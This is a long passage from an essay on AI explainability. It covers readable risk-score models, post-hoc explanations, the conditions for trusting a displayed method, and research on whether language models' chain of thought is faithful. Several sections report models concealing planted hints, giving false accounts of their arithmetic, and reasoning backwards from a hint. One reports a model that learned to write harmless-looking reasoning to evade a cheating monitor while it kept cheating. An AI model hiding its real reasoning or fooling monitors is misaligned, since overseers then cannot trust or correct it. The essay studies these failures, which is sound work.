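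Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding false assumptions and correcting the data. She accepts that neural networks have greatly improved results on images, but thinks developers can make even those networks partly readable.

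Her evidence is stronger for risk scores than for machine judgement in general. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience as of 2018. Nobody has produced a short list of rules that can do what OpenAI's proof-writing model does.

### Explanations added afterwards

When a model is too complicated to read, developers often add a post-hoc explanation. After the model answers, a second program typically indicates what drove the answer. One well-known program, LIME, tests the model from outside on cases similar to the one in question. It then fits a simple weighted sum that gives nearly the same answers for those cases. To explain a flu diagnosis, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue.

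Creel points out that the diagnostic system itself never computes that simple sum. It may weigh thousands of tiny factors that don't correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. She still finds the list useful, because a doctor who saw toe injuries among the main reasons for diagnosing short sight would know the system had learned something odd.

Rudin is much less forgiving. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any explanation people need alongside the model must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanation describes how the model works, because two programs can give the same answers while relying on different factors.

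Another weakness of heat maps is that they show which part of an image influenced the network, but not how the network used it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

People can have reason to trust a black box even if a tenth of its explanations are wrong, though Rudin concludes otherwise. They may have measured its accuracy separately, and an imperfect explanation can still expose a gross fault, as Rudin herself says of a medical case. But her objection holds when someone uses an explanation to justify a particular answer, since that explanation may be one of the wrong ones.

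### An argument for the answer, or an account of its cause

Suppose the scan-reading program reports a malignant tumour and adds that the mass has irregular, spiky edges. The doctor can use this remark in two ways. The first is to look at the edges herself. Spiky edges are a recognised sign of cancer, so if she sees them, she has a reason to believe the report that does not depend on the program. This makes the remark an offered argument, meaning reasons for an answer that people can assess whatever process produced the answer.

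She can instead treat the remark as a causal account, a description of how the program actually reached its answer. She may then conclude that the program uses the right features and trust it on the next scan, where she can't make out the edges. This is reasonable only if the account is faithful enough, where faithfulness is the degree to which a causal account matches the process that produced the answer.

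Suppose the program had responded to a label that the X-ray machine printed in the corner of the image. The edges are still spiky, so the program's argument is as good as before. But its account of what caused its answer is false, and the doctor has lost her reason to trust the program on the next scan. If the program had truthfully reported that the label caused its answer, she would have learned not to rely on the program, but she would still not know whether this patient has cancer.

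An argument offered by a machine therefore helps a reader verify the content of its answer, but only if the reader can assess the argument. The proofs that OpenAI published in Lean are the clearest example.

Outside mathematics, the process that produced an argument matters more. Omitted evidence can't undermine a valid proof, but an argument for a forecast may be sound at every stated step and still omit the strongest evidence against its conclusion. The council can check the forecast's flooding figures. To find out whether the system left out a plan for new sea walls, it has to search for such a plan itself or know how the system selected its evidence. If the council relies on the system's selection, it is again relying on a causal account.

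### Four premises

The step from a causal account to a true answer needs four premises:

1. The method shown is the one the machine used.
2. That method gives the right answer here if its inputs are true.
3. The machine applied the method correctly in this case.
4. The inputs in this case were true.

If all four premises hold, the answer is right. People who have seen a sensible method tend to focus on whether it is sensible, and can easily overlook the other premises.

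A court that uses the Broward County rules can be confident that the method shown is the one used, because the rules are the whole model and anyone can apply them to check the prediction. Outsiders cannot check COMPAS this way because its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of factors, to the COMPAS scores. Race contributed to the sum even after ProPublica allowed for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers this a mistake because COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and if a weighted sum fits the effect of age badly, the race term may make up the difference. COMPAS may therefore make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. For a language model's chain of thought, researchers have to find out by experiment whether the method shown is the one used.

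Some methods always give the right answer from correct inputs, and a reader can see why. To find the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, 147. It then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and 147 by 21, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. Each new pair of numbers has exactly the same common divisors as the pair before it, so the method cannot go wrong.

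Other methods give right answers only by luck. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease without showing anything about the patient's body. The network could do well at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment. According to Rudin, a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the fault.

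Most methods fall between these extremes. A judge can read the Broward County rules in a minute and still not know how often their predictions come true. Confidence in the rules therefore depends on their record in past cases, and a judge in another state has to ask whether that record applies there. The record may also be unimpressive. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, cites a finding by Dressel and Farid that COMPAS did not predict significantly better than untrained people. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, so they probably don't either. Reading a method can show why it will fail, but unless the reader can prove that it works, they need other evidence of how often it succeeds. Reliabilists such as Durán would ask for that success rate directly.

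It is easy to confirm that a short method was applied correctly. A 22-year-old man with two prior offences does not match the first Broward County rule but does match the next, so the rules predict an arrest, and a clerk can confirm this in seconds. This is harder for large programs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Creel recounts that comparing the results uncovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists found these errors because the two answers disagreed, so their check was closer to content verification than to inspection of a method. Hardware can also fail. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and reading the program's code would not reveal the corruption.

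The inputs can hardly be false when the question supplies them, as with the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. But someone has to enter the facts about a defendant, and Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS and sometimes determine bail decisions. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. A form with only the three facts that the Broward County rules use (age, sex and number of prior offences) would have an error about 3% of the time, so short methods have the advantage of fewer input errors, which has little to do with understanding the method.

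Correct entries can mislead too. Many risk scores use the number of past arrests to predict future offences. If the police arrest members of one group more often than members of another for the same conduct, the count of arrests may be accurate and still exaggerate how much crime the first group commits. One could call this a false input, because the count is wrong as a measure of the person's offences, or a bad method, because it treats arrests as offences. Either description will do, but inspectors have to agree on one. Otherwise the person who checks the data may approve the arrest counts as accurate, while the person who checks the method assumes that they measure crime.

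### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose that someone who has studied a system thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the method shown is the one used. Given that it is, she puts the probability that the method gives the right answer here from true inputs at 0.95. Given both of these, she thinks it 0.95 likely that the machine applied the method correctly, and given all three, 0.95 likely that the inputs were true. The figures are invented, but none of them looks alarming. The probability that all four premises hold is

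0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

Each figure has to be conditional on the premises before it because the premises may be related. For example, a company that gives a misleading account of its method may also be careless about its code. Multiplying four estimates made independently would ignore such connections.

The result, 0.69, is a floor under the probability that the answer is right. It is not an estimate of that probability, because an answer can be right even when a premise fails. A program that responds to the word "portable" will still be right about many patients, and two mistakes may cancel out. If q is the probability that the answer is right when at least one premise fails, then

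probability that the answer is right ≈ 0.69 + 0.31 × q

The result is 0.69 if q is 0, about 0.84 if q is 0.5, and about 0.97 if q is 0.9. A high q is quite possible. For example, if 95 out of 100 patients have no tumour, a program that reports a clear scan will usually be right even if its method is worthless.

The four premises give no information about q. Estimating it requires cases with known answers, which would show how often the system is right when its displayed method, its code or its data is at fault. Seeing the method alone can't justify more confidence than the floor, and the floor may be lower than the confidence a person already had. If 95% of patients have no tumour, she could be 95% confident that a scan is clear before reading anything about the program, well above a floor of 0.69.

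In this example, transparency would help most by raising the 0.8. Replacing the system with an equally good one whose method is fully readable would raise that figure to 1 and the floor to about 0.86. Raising one of the 0.95s to 1 would lift the floor only to 0.72. This supports Rudin's position, provided that the readable model is as good. If its chance of giving the right answer from true inputs were only 0.7, the floor would be 1 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.63, which is lower than before.

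### Who has to see the method

Different people can judge different premises among the four. A defendant knows better than most people whether a form gives his age and record correctly. Programmers can look for mistakes in the code, and statisticians can study whether the method works. Finding out whether the method shown is the one used may take specialists with full access to the system. Access may achieve little for someone without the relevant skills. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford similarly criticise the tendency to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

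It also matters why a method is hidden. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be a readable model if its owner published it, so a law or a court order could make it transparent, but no court order can make a large neural network readable. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no software is beyond understanding, because people can always examine its mechanism, and can understand it at a higher level through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. This is a good answer to a company that claims nobody could explain its product. But a doctor who knows that a program was built to find tumours, and how often it finds them, still doesn't know how it reached its result for a particular scan.

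Most people will never inspect an AI system and will have to rely on others to do it. Lukas Finnveden suggests how this might work in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to improve how society forms its beliefs. He wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to verify claims about AI methods. Institutions with different political affiliations could examine one central project. Or each could train its own AI system to seek the truth, and people could see whether the systems reached similar conclusions.

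The city council would then be trusting inspectors instead of the forecasting company, and the inspectors have less to gain from a favourable verdict. Inspectors can also see trade secrets that a company would never publish. If inspectors chosen by rival parties agree, a councillor has good reason to think party loyalty does not explain their verdict.

Their agreement is less reassuring about errors that have nothing to do with politics. If every institution uses the same faulty test to find out whether a displayed method is the real one, they will all make the same mistake. Separately trained systems may also make the same error if they learned from much the same data. Still, training them separately is useful because when they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and people can learn this without understanding either. The comparison of CLASS and CAMB also illustrates this advantage.

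Inspectors would also have trouble establishing that a method works on questions whose answers nobody can check. Forethought proposes studying forecasts of one to twelve months to learn about longer ones. Researchers would find out which kinds of reasoning did well and describe the findings in understandable terms, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed. People could then judge whether a finding is likely to hold over longer periods. A separate team would try to make the AI systems subtly misleading, to see whether the people they advised noticed. If they did not, Finnveden would assume that a deceptive system could mislead people about long-range forecasts too. This is a sensible test of the inspectors, but it can't show that reasoning which works over one year also works over twenty, when slow changes such as rising seas matter more.

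People may also have too much to inspect. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that critical human review could become obsolete as AI agents produce and evaluate more of our knowledge. They want trust in these agents to depend on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and good intellectual conduct, with technical systems that record where information came from. Demonstrating competence again requires cases in which someone can tell whether the agent was right.

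### The power to contest a decision

Walmsley tentatively suggests that when nobody can make a system's workings clear, the power to contest its decisions can take the place of transparency, because people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. He describes three ways this could work. A person could review the system's output and hear objections, as when a judge treats a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence among others. Developers could ask users during development whether the system seems accurate and fair. And a successful challenge could count as an error in the system's further training, much as a music service adjusts its recommendations when a listener dislikes a song.

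The proposal works well when the person affected can show that the answer is wrong. If a bank's system rejects an applicant because it lists a debt as unpaid, and he has a receipt for the payment, he can successfully challenge the rejection without knowing how the system works. In effect, he has checked one of its inputs. But someone must first tell him that the debt counted against him, so even this challenge requires a little transparency.

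A defendant with a high risk score is in a worse position. He can't prove that he will commit no crime in the next two years, and if the court keeps him in prison, he loses the chance to show it. Walmsley acknowledges that unfairness in a single decision is hard to establish, because the decision's defenders can usually find a plausible argument for it. Patterns across many decisions are easier to establish. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to label black defendants higher-risk as white defendants. That comparison used only scores and outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the disputed claim about how COMPAS works. It gives a reason to challenge the use of COMPAS, but doesn't show which individual scores were wrong.

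Learning from challenges has a further problem, since people rarely contest mistakes in their favour. Defendants will object mainly to scores that are too high, so if developers took every objection as proof of an error, they would train the system to give low scores. Walmsley sees that the comparison with music is imperfect, because the state and the defendant want different things. He suggests using better signals, such as how often parole boards overrule the system or whether borrowers repay loans after it predicted they would default. The first is only as good as the boards' judgement. The second is sounder, but it exists only for borrowers who received a loan despite the prediction.

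Walmsley's main concern is fairness, and a hearing can make a process fairer even when nobody can establish the truth. At a public meeting, residents could contest the city's population forecast by pointing out an outdated figure for rents or an assumption about flooding that no engineer would accept, and the council could have the forecast redone. If they objected only that the city would not shrink by a tenth, the council could not rule on the objection before 2046.

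## Whether the displayed reasoning is the reasoning used

A resident who disputes the rent figure in a population forecast assumes that the figure affected the forecast. If a language model wrote the forecast, it may have arrived at the predicted loss of a tenth in some other way, in which case correcting the rents in its stated reasoning would change nothing. Many researchers also assume that a model's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. They found that 21.7% contained methods or safety arguments that work only if the chain of thought describes what the model computed. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

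### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they led to it. It can leave out most of the network's computation, but nothing important. They divide faithfulness into four requirements. To illustrate them, suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

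The displayed reasoning is causally relevant only if every step affects the answer. If someone changes the text to say that the longest side is not 13 cm and the model still answers 30, the step about the longest side was irrelevant.

Causal dependence requires the answer to result from the displayed reasoning. Suppose the question comes with a false note that 5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm. A model might work out the longest side correctly but then copy the total from the note and answer 32 without mentioning the note. The displayed steps would then not explain its answer.

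The text is complete only if it states every critical cause of the answer. A model might do the calculation it displays and also recall the same triangle from its training data. If that memory contributed to the answer, the text is incomplete, even though everything in it is true.

Sound reasoning meets the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. If a model wrote that a triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm has a longest side of 5 + 12 = 17 cm and a perimeter of 34 cm, and it did reach its answer this way, its description of its reasoning would be accurate but the reasoning would be unsound.

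The soundness requirement fits poorly with the other three. Barez and colleagues concede that faithfulness doesn't strictly require soundness, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four requirements jointly necessary. Leaving soundness out is clearer, since an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers look for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought. The result is usually a percentage:

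faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential early test in 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for new questions and wrote detailed reasons for it, but never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. Even a critic of this research accepts, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, that the experiment rules out the simplest account, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

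In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave the models questions with six kinds of hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space can't explain the omissions.

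In March 2026, a much larger study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. The models were given hints, such as claims that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from a stolen answer key. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models mentioned the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

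For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that he used a broader definition of a mention. The definition has a large effect. On the same responses, the overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 82.6% when Young first searched for telltale words and left only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A figure such as "75% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader also knows which hints the researchers used and what they counted as a mention.

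Many of these models write their chain of thought separately from the answer that the user sees, and the answer often has its own short explanation. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
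| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, such words appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 answers. The search was crude because it treated the word "source", for example, as a mention of a hint hidden in the question's metadata, when a model could easily use that word for another reason. But the gap is so large that someone who reads only the explanation in the answer would probably miss many of the influences that appear in the chain of thought.

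Asking a model whether it noticed a hint doesn't show whether the hint influenced its answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and found that they mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of trials. When he asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they confirmed it in 99.4%. He concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had nothing to disclose. When asked, a model could also find the hint by rereading the question, even if the hint had played no part in its first answer.

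Mehta also told models in advance to look for hints and report them. They then reported every hint in the main experiment, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of cases where the question had none. A user who gives this instruction therefore cannot tell from a model's report whether a hint influenced its answer.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a large language model on eight multiple-choice tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

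In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the false figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. In this case the written reasoning affected the answer.

Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought often had little effect on the model's answer. On three tests of school science, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. This is probably because the model needed written steps for algebra but not for the science. The steps raised its accuracy in algebra from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science test it was right 96% of the time with or without them. They also found that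 larger models relied less on the chain of thought on most tasks.

Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from the extra computing time that a longer text allows. Rewording the text, to test for a hidden code in the choice of words, left accuracy about the same. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models did improve with filler text after suitable training, so the result with the dots does not hold for every model.

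An experiment on very small models shows why reading a model's written steps can't settle whether it used them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained models to do arithmetic in which the numbers start again at 0 after 96, so that −1 becomes 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model writes the intermediate step 18 − 19 and then the answer 96, whether it calculates from that step or directly from the original question. If we change the step to 30 − 19, a model that calculates from the step will answer 11, while one that calculates directly from the question will still answer 96.

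The models learned to use the intermediate steps when few of the steps in their training data were wrong, and learned to skip them above a certain error rate. Wang and colleagues think training favours the written step at first because finishing 18 − 19 takes one operation, while solving the original expression takes two. Their models had only three layers, so the experiment shows how unfaithful reasoning can arise, but not how common it is in commercial systems.

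Editing tests can understate or overstate a step's importance. If a network can reach an answer by two routes, deleting the step that expresses one of them may leave the answer unchanged, even though the network had used that route. Barez and colleagues also warn that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted step was important.

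In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied a similar test to saliency maps, which are heat maps of images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. A map that describes the learned method should then look different. Some popular techniques, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, while others passed. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the choice of tasks may explain some of the failures. Passing is weak evidence in any case, because a map can depend on what the network learned and still misdescribe it.

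### How a model added 36 and 59

Hints and edits show what changes an answer, but not what happens inside the network. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They approximated the network with a large set of features, each responding to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

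One of the tasks was 36 + 59. The network added the numbers along two paths at once. The first path estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result in the low nineties. The second path used only the last digits, like a table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network then combined the two results to get 95, the only number in the right range that ends in 5.

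When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The model's training text contains many descriptions of this method, and the model reproduced one instead of describing its own computation. Barez and colleagues class the description as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup table. If the network never carried a digit, as the tracing indicates, the description is also false.

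The description works as an argument, since anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95. But it could mislead someone who reads it as an account of how the model got the answer and wants to know which other sums to trust. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while a rough estimate and a correct last digit don't determine the middle digits of a long sum. A user who believed the description might therefore expect the model to add two twenty-digit numbers as reliably as it adds 36 and 59.

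The model wrote this description afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is a post-hoc explanation rather than a chain of thought. The same researchers also traced an example of false reasoning that came before an answer. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply a cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from the hint to find that the cosine would have to be 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine.

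Tracing gives more direct evidence than hint tests, but it is slow. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods scale poorly to large models and can be hard even for experts to interpret. The traced features also only approximate the network, so researchers must also test whether the tracing is faithful, for instance by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as the tracing predicts.

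### Informative reasoning that is not fully faithful

A planted hint is an unusual influence, and some researchers think the hint studies prove less than they seem to. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's failure to mention a hint is not enough to show that its reasoning is unfaithful. Drawing that conclusion requires assuming that a network's computation can be written out neatly as a step-by-step account. A summary that leaves out one influence may still describe others correctly.

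METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised the more practical objection in 2025 that Anthropic's hints were simple enough for the models to use without writing anything down, so there was no particular reason for the hints to appear in the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* examines what happens when a model needs written reasoning to use a clue.

The researchers chose mathematical questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, and added clues that gave away the answer. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to work out. In one, an email stated that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. They also measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, they found only three in which the model plausibly hid its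 use of the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors.

This result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails the strict standard because the model gave a false source for the calculation, but METR accepts it under the relaxed one because the model showed every important step.

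The researchers then tested whether a reader who didn't know about the clue could tell that a model had used it. They gave another language model, OpenAI's o3, the question and the chain of thought, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with the easiest clues, even though the models often didn't mention using them.

The detector's usefulness depends on how common the behaviour is. If a model used clues in 1% of 10,000 runs, the detector would correctly flag about 99 runs and wrongly flag about 376, so roughly four out of five flags would be wrong. An inspector could still read 475 flagged runs much faster than all 10,000. The experiment's prompt may also have made models more open about using the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed models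 to use them.

All of this helps people supervise a model more than it helps them decide whether to believe an answer. METR's clues gave away correct answers, so whenever the detector correctly flagged a run, the answer was also correct. Knowing that the model had taken a shortcut would help an inspector looking for cheating, but a user who only wanted the solution would have been wrong to reject the answer.

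METR's findings are encouraging for difficult questions, since a model is more likely to need written reasoning to answer them. But the questions that are hard for a model may not be the ones that are hard for people. Lanham and colleagues' comparison of larger and smaller models also suggests that if newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, the text could show less of it.

Training can also make the text less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model during training when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading it.

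People also give poor accounts of their own reasons, so one could ask why machines should have to do better. Barez and colleagues reply, among other things, that developers can examine a network's internal activity in ways that law and ordinary morality would forbid with a person's thoughts.

### Faithful reasoning and right answers

A faithful account can describe bad reasoning. A faithful explanation of the X-ray program would have shown that it relied on the word "portable", but would not have made the program more reliable. A right answer can also come with an unfaithful account. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the next step without comment and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps with 16 cm would have given the wrong perimeter.

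Early experiments suggested that a model can rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves its accuracy or lowers it. Lanham and colleagues found that their model relied heavily on its chain of thought in a test of logical reasoning, although the chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. In another test, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the model relied on its reasoning more than it did in four other tests where accuracy rose.

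A later comparison gives only weak evidence that faithfulness and accuracy move in opposite directions. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) had models attempt 100 school mathematics problems once, then several times with a majority vote. With five attempts, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%, while its faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. The score is the share of attempts in which the written reasoning led to a different answer from the one the model gave without reasoning. This is a crude measure, since a model that can solve an easy problem either way gets a low score. The large rise is also probably a measurement error, because the score is an average over single attempts and making more of them should hardly change it.

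The most careful study of the question appeared in November 2026. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the steps that a text presents as supporting each other with the steps that influence each other in the model. Suppose the fifth step of a solution claims to follow from the fourth alone. If hiding the second step from the model changes its predictions about what the fifth will say, then the fifth also depends on the second, and the text doesn't disclose this. The researchers add up such dependence over the whole response. If D₂ is the dependence on steps that the text presents as support, and D₁ is the dependence on other earlier steps, then

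unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

A response with D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 4 would score 0.2. The researchers also score the final answer on its own.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues gave a model the answer it had reached before, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of its final answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics test and also rose on the other two tests. The measure therefore responds to at least some hidden influences.

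They then compared right and wrong answers from five open-weight models on two mathematics tests and a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and correctness. For the largest model, they measured the difference with Cliff's δ, which compares every wrong answer with every right one. It is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, minus the share in which the right answer does. A value of 0 means that neither kind of answer tends to score higher.

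| Test | δ for the whole response | δ for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.188 | −0.124 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (mathematics) | 0.147 | −0.121 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (Wikipedia) | −0.181 | 0.253 |

The first value means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen wrong answer would have less faithful reasoning than a randomly chosen right one about 59% of the time. On the Wikipedia questions, right answers tended to have the less faithful reasoning. Both patterns were reversed in the scores for the final answer. A user who rejected every answer with unfaithful reasoning would have gained a little on one test and lost a little on another.

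The researchers did find a clear association with uncertainty. In every model and test, when the final answer depended more on undisclosed steps, the model had usually spread its predictions over more alternatives. The score might therefore be useful as a warning, although a model can be confident and wrong.

Some limits of the study weaken its negative result. The largest model has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than some of the open-weight models in the hint studies. Another language model judged which steps support which, and it may have made mistakes. The formula also compares only the written steps with one another, so at best it indirectly captures what a model takes straight from the question or from memory. A better measure could still correlate with correctness. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to be more faithful, but on the first mathematics test its score was only slightly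 lower than with ordinary training (18.3% instead of 19.8%), and its accuracy was only slightly higher (78.8% instead of 78.2%). These differences are too small to show whether more faithful reasoning produces more right answers.

On this evidence, faithful reasoning is not a sign that an answer is right. When someone argues that an answer is true because the method is visible, faithfulness supports only the premise that the machine used the method it showed.

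Faithfulness could still help a reader who looks for faults in the reasoning. Suppose two systems each make 100 forecasts and get 70 right. The first system's accounts are faithful, and in 20 of its 30 wrong forecasts they reveal a flaw that an expert reader can spot. If she rejects only those 20, she keeps 80 forecasts, of which 70 (87.5%) are right. The second system's accounts are unfaithful and always look sound, so she keeps all 100 forecasts, of which 70% are right. The first system is more useful to her, but a comparison of faithfulness with correctness would find no association because both systems are equally accurate.

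Liu and colleagues did not test whether readers gain in this way. To find out, researchers would have to show people faithful and unfaithful reasoning for questions with known answers, and count how many wrong answers people rejected with each kind. The gain in the example comes entirely from the expert recognising the 20 flaws. A city council that found all 100 of the first system's accounts convincing would keep all 100 forecasts and be right no more often than with the second system.

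## Why convincing explanations can mislead people

If the council keeps all 100 forecasts because every explanation sounds right, it is responding to the explanations' persuasiveness, which is how much they lead people to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Researchers can measure this by showing two groups the same answers and giving only one group the explanations. If 60% of people accept an answer without an explanation and 75% accept it with one, the explanation raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, and it could have done so even if the answer was false.

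Persuasive explanations can be faithful or unfaithful, and so can unpersuasive ones:

| | Persuasive | Unpersuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A maze-solving program draws the route it found to the exit. | An X-ray program correctly lists the word "portable" on the image as the main reason for its diagnosis. |
| Unfaithful | Claude 3.5 Haiku writes that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. | The X-ray program, which relied on the word "portable", lists a shadow that no doctor can find in the image. |

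An answer in any of these four groups can be right or wrong. Haiku's sum was right although its account was false. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of the opposite case. A program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening sentences, which praise the special effects. Those sentences may have driven the answer, and a hurried reader would find them convincing, but the answer is wrong because the review ends by calling the film terrible.

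Readers can tell whether an explanation persuades them, but whether it is faithful depends on a process inside the machine that they can't observe. Users may still believe they can see that process. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when it cited sources or went step by step. The three who firmly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models.

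### When a convincing explanation is evidence

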